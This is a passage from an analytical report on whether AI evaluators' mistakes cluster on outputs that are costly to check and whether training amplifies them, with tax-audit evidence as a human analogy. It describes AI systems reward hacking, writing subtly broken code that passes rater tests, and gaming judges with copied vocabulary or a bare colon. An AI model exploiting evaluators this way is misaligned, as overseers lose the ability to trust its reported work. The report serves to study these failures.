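# Do evaluator errors concentrate where checking is costly?

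## The claim and the terms it depends on

Developers train AI systems on judgments of their output. A person rates an answer, a test suite runs a program, or another model grades an essay, and training then makes the behaviour that scored well more common. Some of these judgments are mistaken. Several AI safety researchers think that the mistakes cluster where checking takes a lot of time or effort, as with long outputs, subtle bugs, and claims a hurried rater can't confirm, and that training steers AI systems toward those mistakes.

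Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave students of computing and electronic engineering ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. The students could run the program on test cases they wrote themselves. They typically wrote two or three simple ones (the average in a pilot was 2.4), without large integers or other awkward inputs. The benchmark that supplied the problems has about 34 tests per problem, which people wrote without a time limit. A program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones passes the students' tests, so they approve it. When the researchers trained the model on a reward that imitated this kind of checking, it learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the students wrote.

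The student is an *evaluator*, which can be a person, a test suite, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Accepting the broken program is a *wrong approval* (a false positive, in statistics), and refusing a sound one would be a *wrong rejection* (a false negative). Her *miss rate* for a kind of flaw is the share of outputs with that flaw that she approves. Miss rates need to be kept separate for each kind of flaw because the same student might catch nearly every program that crashes immediately and almost none that fail only on large integers, and an average would hide that difference.

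### How a judgment becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare or rate a sample of outputs. A separate model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. Then the system under training produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model does this scoring because human ratings are slow and costly to collect.

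Wen and colleagues separate three rewards: the correctness that developers want, the rating that a person with limited time gives, and the score that training uses. Each is easier to obtain than the one before. The last is the *proxy*, which is optimized in place of what people really want. For programming, the researchers had too few ratings to fit a reward model, so their proxy was a rule that gave full reward for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the students' correlation with one another (0.63) and higher than that of actual correctness (0.49). Measuring actual correctness takes a *deep audit*, a slow and expensive check of a sampled output that is more accurate than the routine check. Here the deep audit was the benchmark's full set of tests.

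Where a program can do the scoring, developers often drop the reward model. The field calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, sort the automatic checkers into programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, programs that run the output (unit tests, proof checkers), and language models that judge a response against a reference. In a common version of RLVR the system makes several attempts at one problem, each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each attempt with its group:

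A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive A makes that kind of attempt more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an A of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If one of the two passed only because the tests checked too little, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. If none of the attempts contains the flaw that the tests overlook, training cannot reinforce it. The *reachability* of an evaluator's error is how often a system already produces the behaviour that triggers it.

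*Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or selection favours outputs with a high proxy score. It does not require changing a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that it can also come from drawing many answers and keeping the best-scored one, or from repeatedly rewriting a system's standing instructions. In one production case Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the rate at which the judge passed the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is an *exploit*, a behaviour that earns a high proxy score without the quality the proxy stands for. Exploits can arise without any understanding of the judge's weakness, because the process keeps whatever scores well.

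### Three claims in one

*Verification cost* is the time, skill or computing needed to judge an output to a given accuracy, and *checkability* is how low that cost is for a given evaluator. The view splits into three claims.

(a) For the same effort, evaluators have a higher miss rate on kinds of output with a higher verification cost.

(b) Optimization moves outputs toward those errors. After training or selection, a larger share of the remaining flaws is costly to check.

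(c) Checkability predicts where exploits appear, and does so better than other predictors.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A reviewer may well miss more bugs in long programs than in short ones, consistent with (a), while training on her verdicts still improves the long programs because she passes correct ones more often than broken ones. Optimization may also find evaluator errors on outputs that take almost no effort to check. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that can be led to approve a response consisting of a single colon, which any person would reject in a second. Outputs can drift toward such errors whether or not (a) is true. Finally, (a) and (b) may both hold on average while (c) fails, because counting what the system already does predicts the next exploit better than the difficulty of checking does.

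### Cost, effort, difficulty and length

Verification cost is easy to confuse with how much the evaluator checked, how hard the task was, and how long the output is.

Mathematics shows most clearly that a hard task with a long output can take little time to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Few tasks are harder and few outputs longer. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent checker accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another needed just over three minutes on 64 (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

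Checking took so little effort only for the proof checkers, and only on the question of whether the proof establishes the formal statement. A person could not have read the proof in a day. People still had to judge whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording. Without that work, the formal statement itself can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including some statements that were vacuous and others that were unprovable.

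A short output can also take a long time to check. In the question-answering half of their study, Wen and colleagues had the model pick one of two answers and argue for it from a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had three minutes.

Vagueness is distinct from the cost of checking. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise when human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, but anyone can supervise it. On a hard-to-supervise task, a reliable verdict may be unavailable no matter how much time or money is spent on checking.

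Evaluator errors can also depend on effort. The AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses those references. Three to five expert reviewers had passed each of the 53 papers. Looking up whether a cited work exists takes about a minute, but the reviewers did not do it for these references and may not have done it for any. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which identified nearly 300 papers with invented references at six conferences on language processing, points to time constraints and heavy workloads.

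A defender of (a) can reply that one lookup takes little effort but forty take a lot, and this has some merit. But if a check counts as costly whenever nobody did it, (a) becomes true by definition. Testing (a) requires measuring the effort of checking independently of the outcome, for instance by timing a careful checker, and then comparing miss rates at equal effort.

### Who holds the claim, and the rival view

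An early version of the claim is about goals. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. One can persuade Bob by trying many methods and keeping those that work. Trial and error doesn't work the same way for helping him figure this out, because no quick measurement separates success from failure. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crimes versus actually preventing crime. He expects machine learning to widen an existing gap between easily measured goals and the rest, because it can search through so many more strategies. In a reply to *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*, he explained that this does not assume fiercer competition, only that easily measured goals become relatively easier to pursue. He thinks people will notice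 the failures and repair the proxies for a while, until the job gets too complex for human reasoning. This is close to (b), on the scale of a whole society, but it doesn't predict which flaw a given training run will find.

Bowkis and colleagues come closer to the full claim when they write that optimization pressure concentrates the mistakes of AI research agents among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. But their statement is about miss rates, which can be high for reasons other than the cost of checking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports overselling and cheating mostly on tasks that are larger, more difficult or not easy to check by program, and attributes this mainly to how training grades hard-to-check work. Size, difficulty and checkability vary together in his description, so their effects can't be separated.

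The rival view comes from research on RLVR. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an evaluator's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the system can find and reproduce them. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the output, so the system has nothing to learn from them. If an error is tied to a feature of the output, such as a keyword, training can reinforce that feature, provided it appears often enough. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduce such errors and report that the effect depends on how often the triggering behaviour appears at the start of training and how closely it correlates with true success at the task.

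Later work has refined this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates how long training takes to discover a shortcut from how fast the shortcut then spreads, and finds that shortcuts less entangled with the task take longer to discover. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds another factor, the number of problems on which a checker accepts the same wrong answer. Training amplifies the answer if the checker accepts it on many problems, but if it does so on only a few, rejections on the other problems push the answer back down. None of these factors is the cost of checking.

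The two views are partly compatible. An exploit needs an evaluator with a weakness and a system that comes across it. Verification cost could determine which weaknesses exist, while reachability determines which ones systems exploit. The two views compete on (c).

### What would count against each

Claim (a) would be weakened if, at equal evaluator effort, miss rates stayed flat as checking required more work, measured independently. It would also be weakened if most of the errors evaluators miss took little work to check, like the invented references.

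Claim (b) needs a comparison before and after optimization. Wen and colleagues restrict theirs to questions that the model gets wrong both times and ask whether people approve the wrong answers more often afterwards. If approval did not rise, (b) would have little support. A rise would not quite be enough to establish (b), since wrong answers might become more persuasive without taking more effort to check.

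The fair test of (c) is to grade known weaknesses in an evaluator for checkability and reachability, predict which ones a system will exploit, and then train the system to find out. If reachability ranks the weaknesses correctly and adding checkability doesn't improve the predictions, (c) is false. The reachability view fails if frequent, well-rewarded triggers don't spread, or if behaviours that were almost absent at the start come to dominate because they were hard to check.

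That comparison would be biased against checkability if it used only known exploits. People find exploits by checking, so the known ones tend to be easy to spot. Exploits that take more effort to find remain unknown until someone thoroughly audits outputs that nobody had reason to suspect.

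## Why selection should favour errors that are costly to check

Simple arithmetic supports the first part of the claim, that a checker with limited time lets through flaws that take a long time to check. Whether selection then makes those flaws more common depends on how the checker treats sound work.

### When a reviewer stops checking

Suppose a reviewer looks for one kind of flaw, which a share p of drafts contain. If the flaw is there, finding it takes her c minutes on average, and she is as likely to come across it in one minute as in the next. This c is the flaw's verification cost. After t minutes she has still missed it with probability e^(−t/c). Let L be the harm of a wrong approval, expressed as the number of minutes of checking it would be worth spending to prevent one. If she sets aside t minutes per draft, her time and the expected harm add up to

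t + pL·e^(−t/c)

Each further minute lowers the expected harm by (pL/c)·e^(−t/c), and this saving shrinks as she goes on. She should stop when it has fallen to one minute's worth. At that point her miss rate is

m = c / (pL)

If c exceeds pL, not even the first minute pays for itself, so she never looks for the flaw and misses every case.

The miss rate therefore rises in proportion to verification cost. Even if she doesn't do this calculation, she is more likely to miss flaws that are costlier to check, because e^(−t/c) increases with c under any fixed time limit t. This is claim (a).

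The formula also contains p and L, though. Suppose L is 100 minutes. Obvious errors occur in 20% of drafts and take 2 minutes to find, so she sets aside 4.6 minutes for them and misses 10%. Subtle errors occur in 5% of drafts and take 4 minutes to find, so she sets aside less than a minute for them and misses 80%. Her miss rate is eight times higher for subtle errors because they take twice as long to find and are a quarter as common. A study that compared miss rates without accounting for how common each error is would overstate the effect of checking time.

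Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a similar budget argument about developers. They assume that every aspect of quality takes some minimum amount of engineering to evaluate. An AI agent with several tools has at least one aspect per tool, such as whether it uses the tool correctly, and more for pairs of tools, such as whether it passes the right output from one to the other. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects and 20 tools at least 210. A developer who can evaluate five aspects per tool covers at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 48% with 20. But the minimum is the same for every aspect, so the model predicts how many will go unchecked but not which ones.

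### Filtering concentrates errors without adding any

Suppose the reviewer now filters 100 drafts, of which 75 are sound, 20 have an obvious error and 5 have a subtle one. She approves all the sound drafts, but rejects 90% of those with obvious errors and 20% of those with subtle ones. That leaves 81 approved drafts: 75 sound, 2 with obvious errors and 4 with subtle errors.

Subtle errors rose from 20% of all errors (5 of 25) to 67% (4 of 6) because the total error rate fell from 25% to 7.4% while the rate of subtle errors barely changed. It was 5% among the original drafts and 4.9% among the approved ones. Anyone who studied only the errors that got through might wrongly conclude that the review had pushed the work towards subtle mistakes.

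Suppose a system learns to produce drafts in the same proportions as the approved ones, the reviewer filters the new drafts, and this repeats for five rounds. More than 99.9% of the remaining errors are then subtle, but only 2.1% of drafts contain one.

Errors that are costly to check can make up a larger share of the remaining errors without becoming more common. This concentration follows almost by arithmetic from unequal miss rates, so if claim (b) is only about shares of the remaining errors, it adds little to (a). Claim (b) is more worrying if it means that these errors become more common relative to sound work.

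### What makes costly errors increase

In each round, the share of every kind of draft grows or shrinks according to its approval rate. After n rounds,

ratio of flawed to sound = starting ratio × (approval rate of flawed / approval rate of sound)^n

The ratio of subtle errors to sound work rises only if the reviewer approves subtle errors more often than sound work. Suppose she becomes suspicious of sound drafts and approves only 70% of them, while still approving 80% of subtle errors and 10% of obvious ones. The ratio starts at 5/75, or 0.067, and reaches 0.13 after five rounds.

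| Rounds completed | Subtle errors per sound draft | Drafts with any error | Approval rate of sound drafts minus that of flawed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 25.0% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 10.3% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 8.5% | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 9.1% | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 10.2% | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 11.5% | −0.10 |

The total error rate falls for two rounds and then rises. Subtle errors increase relative to sound work from the start, but the rapid loss of obvious errors initially hides this.

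The last column is a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that it governs the kind of training that compares each attempt with its group. A correct attempt earns a higher average advantage than an incorrect one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is now the share of incorrect outputs and η the learning rate, then p changes over time as

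dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Training eliminates incorrect outputs when J is positive and makes them dominant when J is negative. The size of J affects only the speed. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. The researchers corrupted the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose with training when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

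Their derivation gives all incorrect outputs the same approval rate. The table shows what can happen when the rates differ. Someone who tested the reviewer at the start would find a J of 0.46 and expect steady improvement, but J changes sign once the obvious errors are gone. (Rad and colleagues do allow J to drift during training, and its sign at any moment still gives the direction.) This may partly explain why Egashira and colleagues find that J, measured as an overall average, poorly predicts whether systematic errors will delay training, stall it or make it collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder case. Training on weak test suites with a positive J did not amplify wrong solutions in any of three model families, but close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to code with real bugs.

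Limited checking cannot make J negative by itself. Suppose a reviewer rejects a draft only when she thinks she has found a flaw, and her false alarms hit sound and flawed drafts equally often. Then she approves flawed drafts at most as often as sound ones, however long their flaws take to find. She approves drafts whose flaws she never finds exactly as often as sound drafts, so the ratio between the two does not change. Similarly, a checker that reads only final answers cannot find flaws in the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that approving a correct answer reached through flawed steps is an error if the developer wanted valid reasoning. The checker approves such answers just as often as properly derived ones, so it favours neither.

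Selection increases the share of hard-to-check errors relative to sound work only if the evaluator judges the sound work more harshly. This could happen if a correct program looks convoluted because it handles awkward inputs, or if an accurate answer includes caveats that a wrong one omits. Rad and colleagues expect that on very hard programming problems, test results may be unrelated to correctness or even predict it worse than chance.

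Selection can also favour subtly flawed work because it takes less effort to produce. Suppose sound drafts are always approved and subtly flawed ones are approved 80% of the time. A system that can put in only a limited amount of effort will get more approvals from flawed drafts if each takes less than 80% of the effort of a sound one. This matters when the system has a time limit or is penalised for length. When it has a fixed number of attempts instead, the effort a draft takes affects only how often the system produces each kind of draft to begin with.

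Graded scores behave similarly. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a judge who scores N candidates and keeps the best. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected gain in quality is ρ times what a perfect judge would achieve. A judge with ρ = 0.5 achieves half the gain, but selecting from more candidates never lowers expected quality. Quality declines only if errors concentrate among the highest-scoring candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar produced such a decline in a toy programming language, using a judge that counted symbols instead of running the programs. Quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, where selection by running the programs reached 0.83. In a richer language, quality levelled off instead of falling. They also asked a language model to write answers that would inflate a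 judge's score, but it failed. Selecting the highest-scoring answers from ordinary samples, however, opened a gap of 0.53 between judged and actual quality.

### Effort moves to what someone measures

So far each draft has been either sound or flawed, but people and AI systems can also shift effort between aspects of the same work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when an employer can measure some aspects better than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

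In the model, an agent decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only a signal x for each one, equal to the effort plus random noise, and pays a wage of αx + β. A task is hard to measure if its noise has a large variance, and for higher-order thinking the variance is infinite. The agent dislikes risk and chooses whatever division of effort suits her best under the pay scheme. If the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best rate of pay for test scores is

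α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more basic teaching and a little more higher-order teaching. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of effort curves, and C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other harder. The denominator reflects the traditional reason for weak incentives, that noisy measurements (σ²) expose a risk-averse agent (r) to risk. The numerator adds a new reason. If the two tasks compete for effort and the unmeasured one is valuable enough, α can drop to zero or below, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If the tasks help each other, so that C₁₂ is negative, the employer should pay more for test scores.

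Their home-contractor example is an extreme case. A contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without extra pay, and he divides them between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which she can't. The job is worthless to her without some attention to detail. Under a fixed wage, he is willing to split his hours as she asks, but any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to spend them all on finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

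The theory has some empirical support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff, with weak incentives, or used independent representatives. They also show that an employer who can split up the work should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another.

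Wang and Huang apply the model to AI. A system gives each aspect of quality an effective weight, which is a mix of the developer's true weight and the weight in the evaluation. Aspects that the evaluation omits keep only part of their true weight. For example, if two aspects each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its correct weight, and the true and evaluation weights are mixed equally, then the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the covered aspect, though an even split would be best.

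These models predict neglect, which differs slightly from wrong approval. Neglecting an aspect leads to wrong approval only if it damages the output and the evaluator would have objected on seeing the damage. Wang and Huang also treat all unevaluated aspects alike, so their result does not single out those that take the most effort to check. Even an aspect that takes no time to check can be neglected if the evaluation gives it too little weight.

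### Attributes missing from the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps optimizing for it.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process could not have settled.

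The minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which reaching it is a disaster. Roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the person's welfare below any given level.

The paper gives the example of a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, optimizing it can at first raise the total to as much as 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But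 the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, for a total of 14.1.

Verification cost affects which attributes the designers include in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly, and community well-being is extremely challenging, so the designers in their example leave out diversity and well-being. The theorems hold whatever the reason for an omission, so an attribute the designers forgot would fare as badly as one they left out because of its cost. If they measure a costly attribute occasionally, for example through deep audits, it has some weight in the proxy and the first theorem no longer covers it.

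The harm is also avoidable within the model. If the robot must leave the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. The person can also keep revising the proxy so that it includes whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

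### What a searcher has to know

An optimizer still has to find the errors that the evaluator misses, and the no-free-lunch theorems limit how well it can do this. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of options, each with a score that a searcher learns only by trying it. They prove that any two search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well on average over all possible ways of assigning scores to options, so on that average a sophisticated method does no better than picking untried options at random.

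When every scoring in a set is equally likely, the search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the scores among the options always produces another scoring in the set (Igel and Toussaint, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*). Finding one of n winning options among N then takes an average of (N + 1)/(n + 1) trials.

Suppose a system can produce 9,999 different outputs, 9 of which are flawed but would be approved by the evaluator. If those 9 could be anywhere, any search method needs 1,000 trials on average to find one. If all 9 are instead among the 999 outputs that take longest to check, a search that starts with those 999 needs only 100 trials on average, while one that starts with the 9,000 quicker ones needs 9,100.

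Some structure is almost certain to exist. With just four options and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of scorings meet Igel and Toussaint's condition. But Wolpert and Macready stress that structure helps only if the search method reflects the particular structure present. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) repeats the point to critics who observe that real problems are not uniformly distributed, arguing that this alone doesn't favour any method.

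Verification cost may be such a structure, and how much it helps depends on what the searcher knows. Ordinary training receives scores but not checking times, so it relies on a regularity closer to reachability, and verification cost can influence it only through the miss rates. A system that knows something about its evaluator could use verification cost directly. If it knew how the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues tested programs, it could infer that a program that fails on large integers would probably be approved, even if it had never had such a program approved. Claim (c) is most likely to hold in this case, because a count of past behaviour would give no warning of an exploit the system had never tried.

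### Where the argument fails

The stopping rule assumes that flaws that take longer to find don't do more harm. If one flaw is as common as another but takes four times as long to find and does forty times the damage, a sensible reviewer who knows about the damage in advance misses it a tenth as often, because she spends much longer looking for it.

The argument also assumes that the reviewer approves whatever she hasn't found fault with. A proof checker instead rejects everything it can't confirm. Under that rule, sound work that takes too much effort to check is wrongly rejected, and optimization favours outputs that are quick to confirm.

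The effort needed for checking must also differ between answers to the same task. Wahi points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection has nothing to exploit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates a judge's error into a part that varies between responses to a prompt and a part that is the same for all of them, which cancels when the judge compares them. If every possible answer to a question takes an hour to check and the judge is equally lenient towards all of them, the judge may be wrong very often without affecting which answer is selected. High error rates on hard tasks are therefore weak evidence of exploits.

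Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Under Afrin and Shihab's formula, if five judges' errors have an average correlation of 0.6, the variance of their averaged error is 68% of a single judge's, compared with 20% if the errors were uncorrelated. Judges who all miss a flaw because none of them has time to look for it are likely to be closer to the correlated case.

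Selection can favour an error only if the model sometimes produces it. Rad and colleagues show that their training dynamics can never create a kind of output whose probability starts at zero. Wahi notes that language models seldom give an output zero probability, so in practice whether a behaviour appears depends on the number of attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16% chance of appearing in 16 attempts at one problem. Over 100,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, it would appear about 160 times.

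Finally, the errors that judges approve most often need not be costly to check. Some language-model judges, for example, accept a single colon as an answer. Suppose such a judge approves sound answers 70% of the time, subtly wrong ones 80% of the time, and the colon 95% of the time. Even if the colon starts out 67 times rarer than the subtle errors, it overtakes them after 25 rounds of selection.

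## Misreporting by people: tax returns and repair services

Tax authorities have long been in the position of the reviewer in the last section. Taxpayers report their own income, and the authority can check some of it easily and some only with great effort. Random audits later establish much of the truth. The resulting data cover both how much people misreport and how much auditors miss, but only the auditors' miss rate bears directly on claim (a).

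### US tax returns

In the United States, employers, banks and other third parties send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records of what they paid to whom. The IRS can check a tax return against these records with very little effort. But nobody sends such records for most of what a self-employed plumber earns. The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) sorts income into four tiers by how much of it third parties report.

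| Third-party reporting | Main kinds of income | Share misreported | Tax lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, and the payer withholds tax | Wages, salaries, tips | 1% | $7 billion |
| Substantial | Pensions, interest, dividends, unemployment pay, Social Security benefits | 6% | $15 billion |
| Some | Partnership income, capital gains | 15% | $43 billion |
| Little or none | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, royalties, farm income | 55% | $126 billion |

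The share misreported is net: underreporting minus overreporting, divided by what people should have reported.

The rows differ in more than how easily the IRS can check the income. When an employer has already withheld the tax, hiding the wages gains a worker much less. McDermott (2023), in *The Federal Tax Gap*, adds that third parties usually send the taxpayer a copy of the record, which helps honest people get the figure right. A sole proprietor who deals in cash and keeps poor records may not know her own income. So the income that takes the IRS most effort to check is often also the hardest to report correctly. The same confounding can affect any comparison of AI outputs, because tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do.

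Honest mistakes probably don't explain most of the gradient, though. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) what examiners found on sole proprietors' returns. About 65% had underreported their income, by $13,500 on average, while 7.5% had overreported it, by $3,500 on average. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. Still, the IRS can't separate evasion from error with the data it has, and GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) gives a wide range for the annual loss to fraud, $116 billion to $304 billion.

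These figures are old, but no newer ones come from completed random audits. The IRS projected a total tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, but it largely assumed that people still complied at the 2014–2016 rates. Bell reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (2026) that the agency has delayed its next update.

### What the auditors miss

The estimates for individuals come from the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns, about 14,000 a year for most of this period. Staff first compare each return with the third-party records. If a simple return matches and nothing seems to be missing, they accept it without contacting the taxpayer. They settle a few simple questions by post or telephone, and an examiner meets the taxpayer in person about anything more complicated. Examiners are typically required to look into items that third-party records can't confirm.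 These are deep audits in this report's terms, and they cover more issues than the audits the IRS runs to collect tax.

In a 1976 study, IRS examiners audited returns without third-party records of income, and the IRS then compared those records with what the examiners had found. For every dollar of unreported income the examiners had detected, the records revealed another $2.28. The examiners had therefore missed about 70% of the total, although anyone with the records could have found the missing income by comparing two numbers. This is unusually clean evidence for (a), because the unreported income is the same with or without the records and only the difficulty of finding it changes.

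When income leaves no records, nobody can look up the true amount after an audit. The IRS instead estimates it by comparing examiners who audited similar returns, a method called *detection controlled estimation*. Roughly, if some examiners find that 5% of a certain kind of income is missing and the most successful find 10%, the method treats 10% as the true figure. For 2001 returns, it produced multipliers, each the ratio of estimated to detected underreporting in face-to-face audits. A multiplier of M means that examiners missed a share 1 − 1/M of the estimated underreporting.

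On returns with no business income and total income under $100,000, the multiplier was 2.0 for more visible income, such as wages, interest and pensions, and 4.2 for less visible income, such as rents. These multipliers imply miss rates of about 50% and 76%. On all other returns, the miss rates are 57% and 70%. Misreporting is also much more common where records are lacking, which gives an examiner good reason to search harder there. Under the stopping rule in the last section, this should lower her miss rate for less visible income. The rate is higher instead, presumably because the longer time needed to find such income outweighs this effect.

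The method can err in either direction. GAO notes that if every examiner overlooks some kind of evasion, the best examiner's results will omit it too. It also notes that if some examiners wrongly conclude that income is missing, the method may scale up everyone else's findings to match. There is good evidence of the first problem. McDermott cites research by Guyton and colleagues on taxpayers who were randomly audited and soon afterward disclosed foreign accounts because of unrelated policy changes. In 93% of these cases, the audit had missed the offshore wealth. In an IRS pilot on returns with more than $30 million of income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally picked out different issues from the examiners who normally do these audits.

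The adjustment for missed income also raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and the sole proprietors' part from $34 billion to $80 billion. If tax lost is proportional to income hidden, removing the adjustment lowers the share of income that sole proprietors misreport from 57% to about 36%. That is still far above the 1% for wages, so the adjustment affects only the size of the gap.

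So even the deep audits used as ground truth are least reliable on the income that takes the most effort to check. Expert audits of AI output probably have the same weakness. If so, studies that rely on them will understate how often routine checks miss the subtlest flaws.

### An experiment in Denmark

The US figures don't show whether sole proprietors hide more income because they can, or because people willing to cheat tend to become sole proprietors. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) come closer to answering this with a field experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They chose half at random for thorough, unannounced audits and deliberately did not audit the other half.

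The audits showed an even steeper gradient than the American one. People evaded tax on about 37% of the income that only they reported, compared with between 0.2% and 0.9%, depending on the category, of the income that a third party also reported. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that self-reported income was about 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of detected evasion. Evasion per krone was therefore more than a hundred times as high for self-reported income as for income that third parties reported.

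The evidence so far has the same weakness as the US comparison, because nobody assigned kinds of income to people at random. A year later, the researchers drew people from both halves and randomly assigned each person a message saying in advance how likely an audit of their next return was, either 0%, 50% or 100%. Because of the random assignment, the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with, so any difference between their returns came from the message.

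People threatened with an audit declared more self-reported income, and so did people whose previous return had been audited. Neither the threats nor the earlier audits had a significant effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. People responded only where the routine check was weak. This is much better evidence that the opportunity to misreport matters than a comparison of wage earners with plumbers, although the researchers varied the expected chance of an audit and not third-party reporting itself.

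The Danish tax schedule also gives some idea of how much the potential gain affects evasion. At certain incomes the tax on each additional krone jumped from 49% to 62%, and many people declared almost exactly those incomes. The audits found that the vast majority of these people had not evaded tax, so most had not reached the threshold by hiding income. Kleven and colleagues conclude that higher tax rates increase evasion of self-reported income, but that the effect is small compared with legal responses such as working less. The chance of escaping detection seems to have mattered more than the size of the gain.

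Character still plays some part, since people declared about 63% of the income that nobody else reported. The true share may be lower, because the audits found that the other 37% was undeclared and could have missed more.

### Taxis and computer repairs

Economists call a service a *credence good* when the buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed. Here the buyer is the evaluator, and a researcher who knows which service is needed can pose as a buyer.

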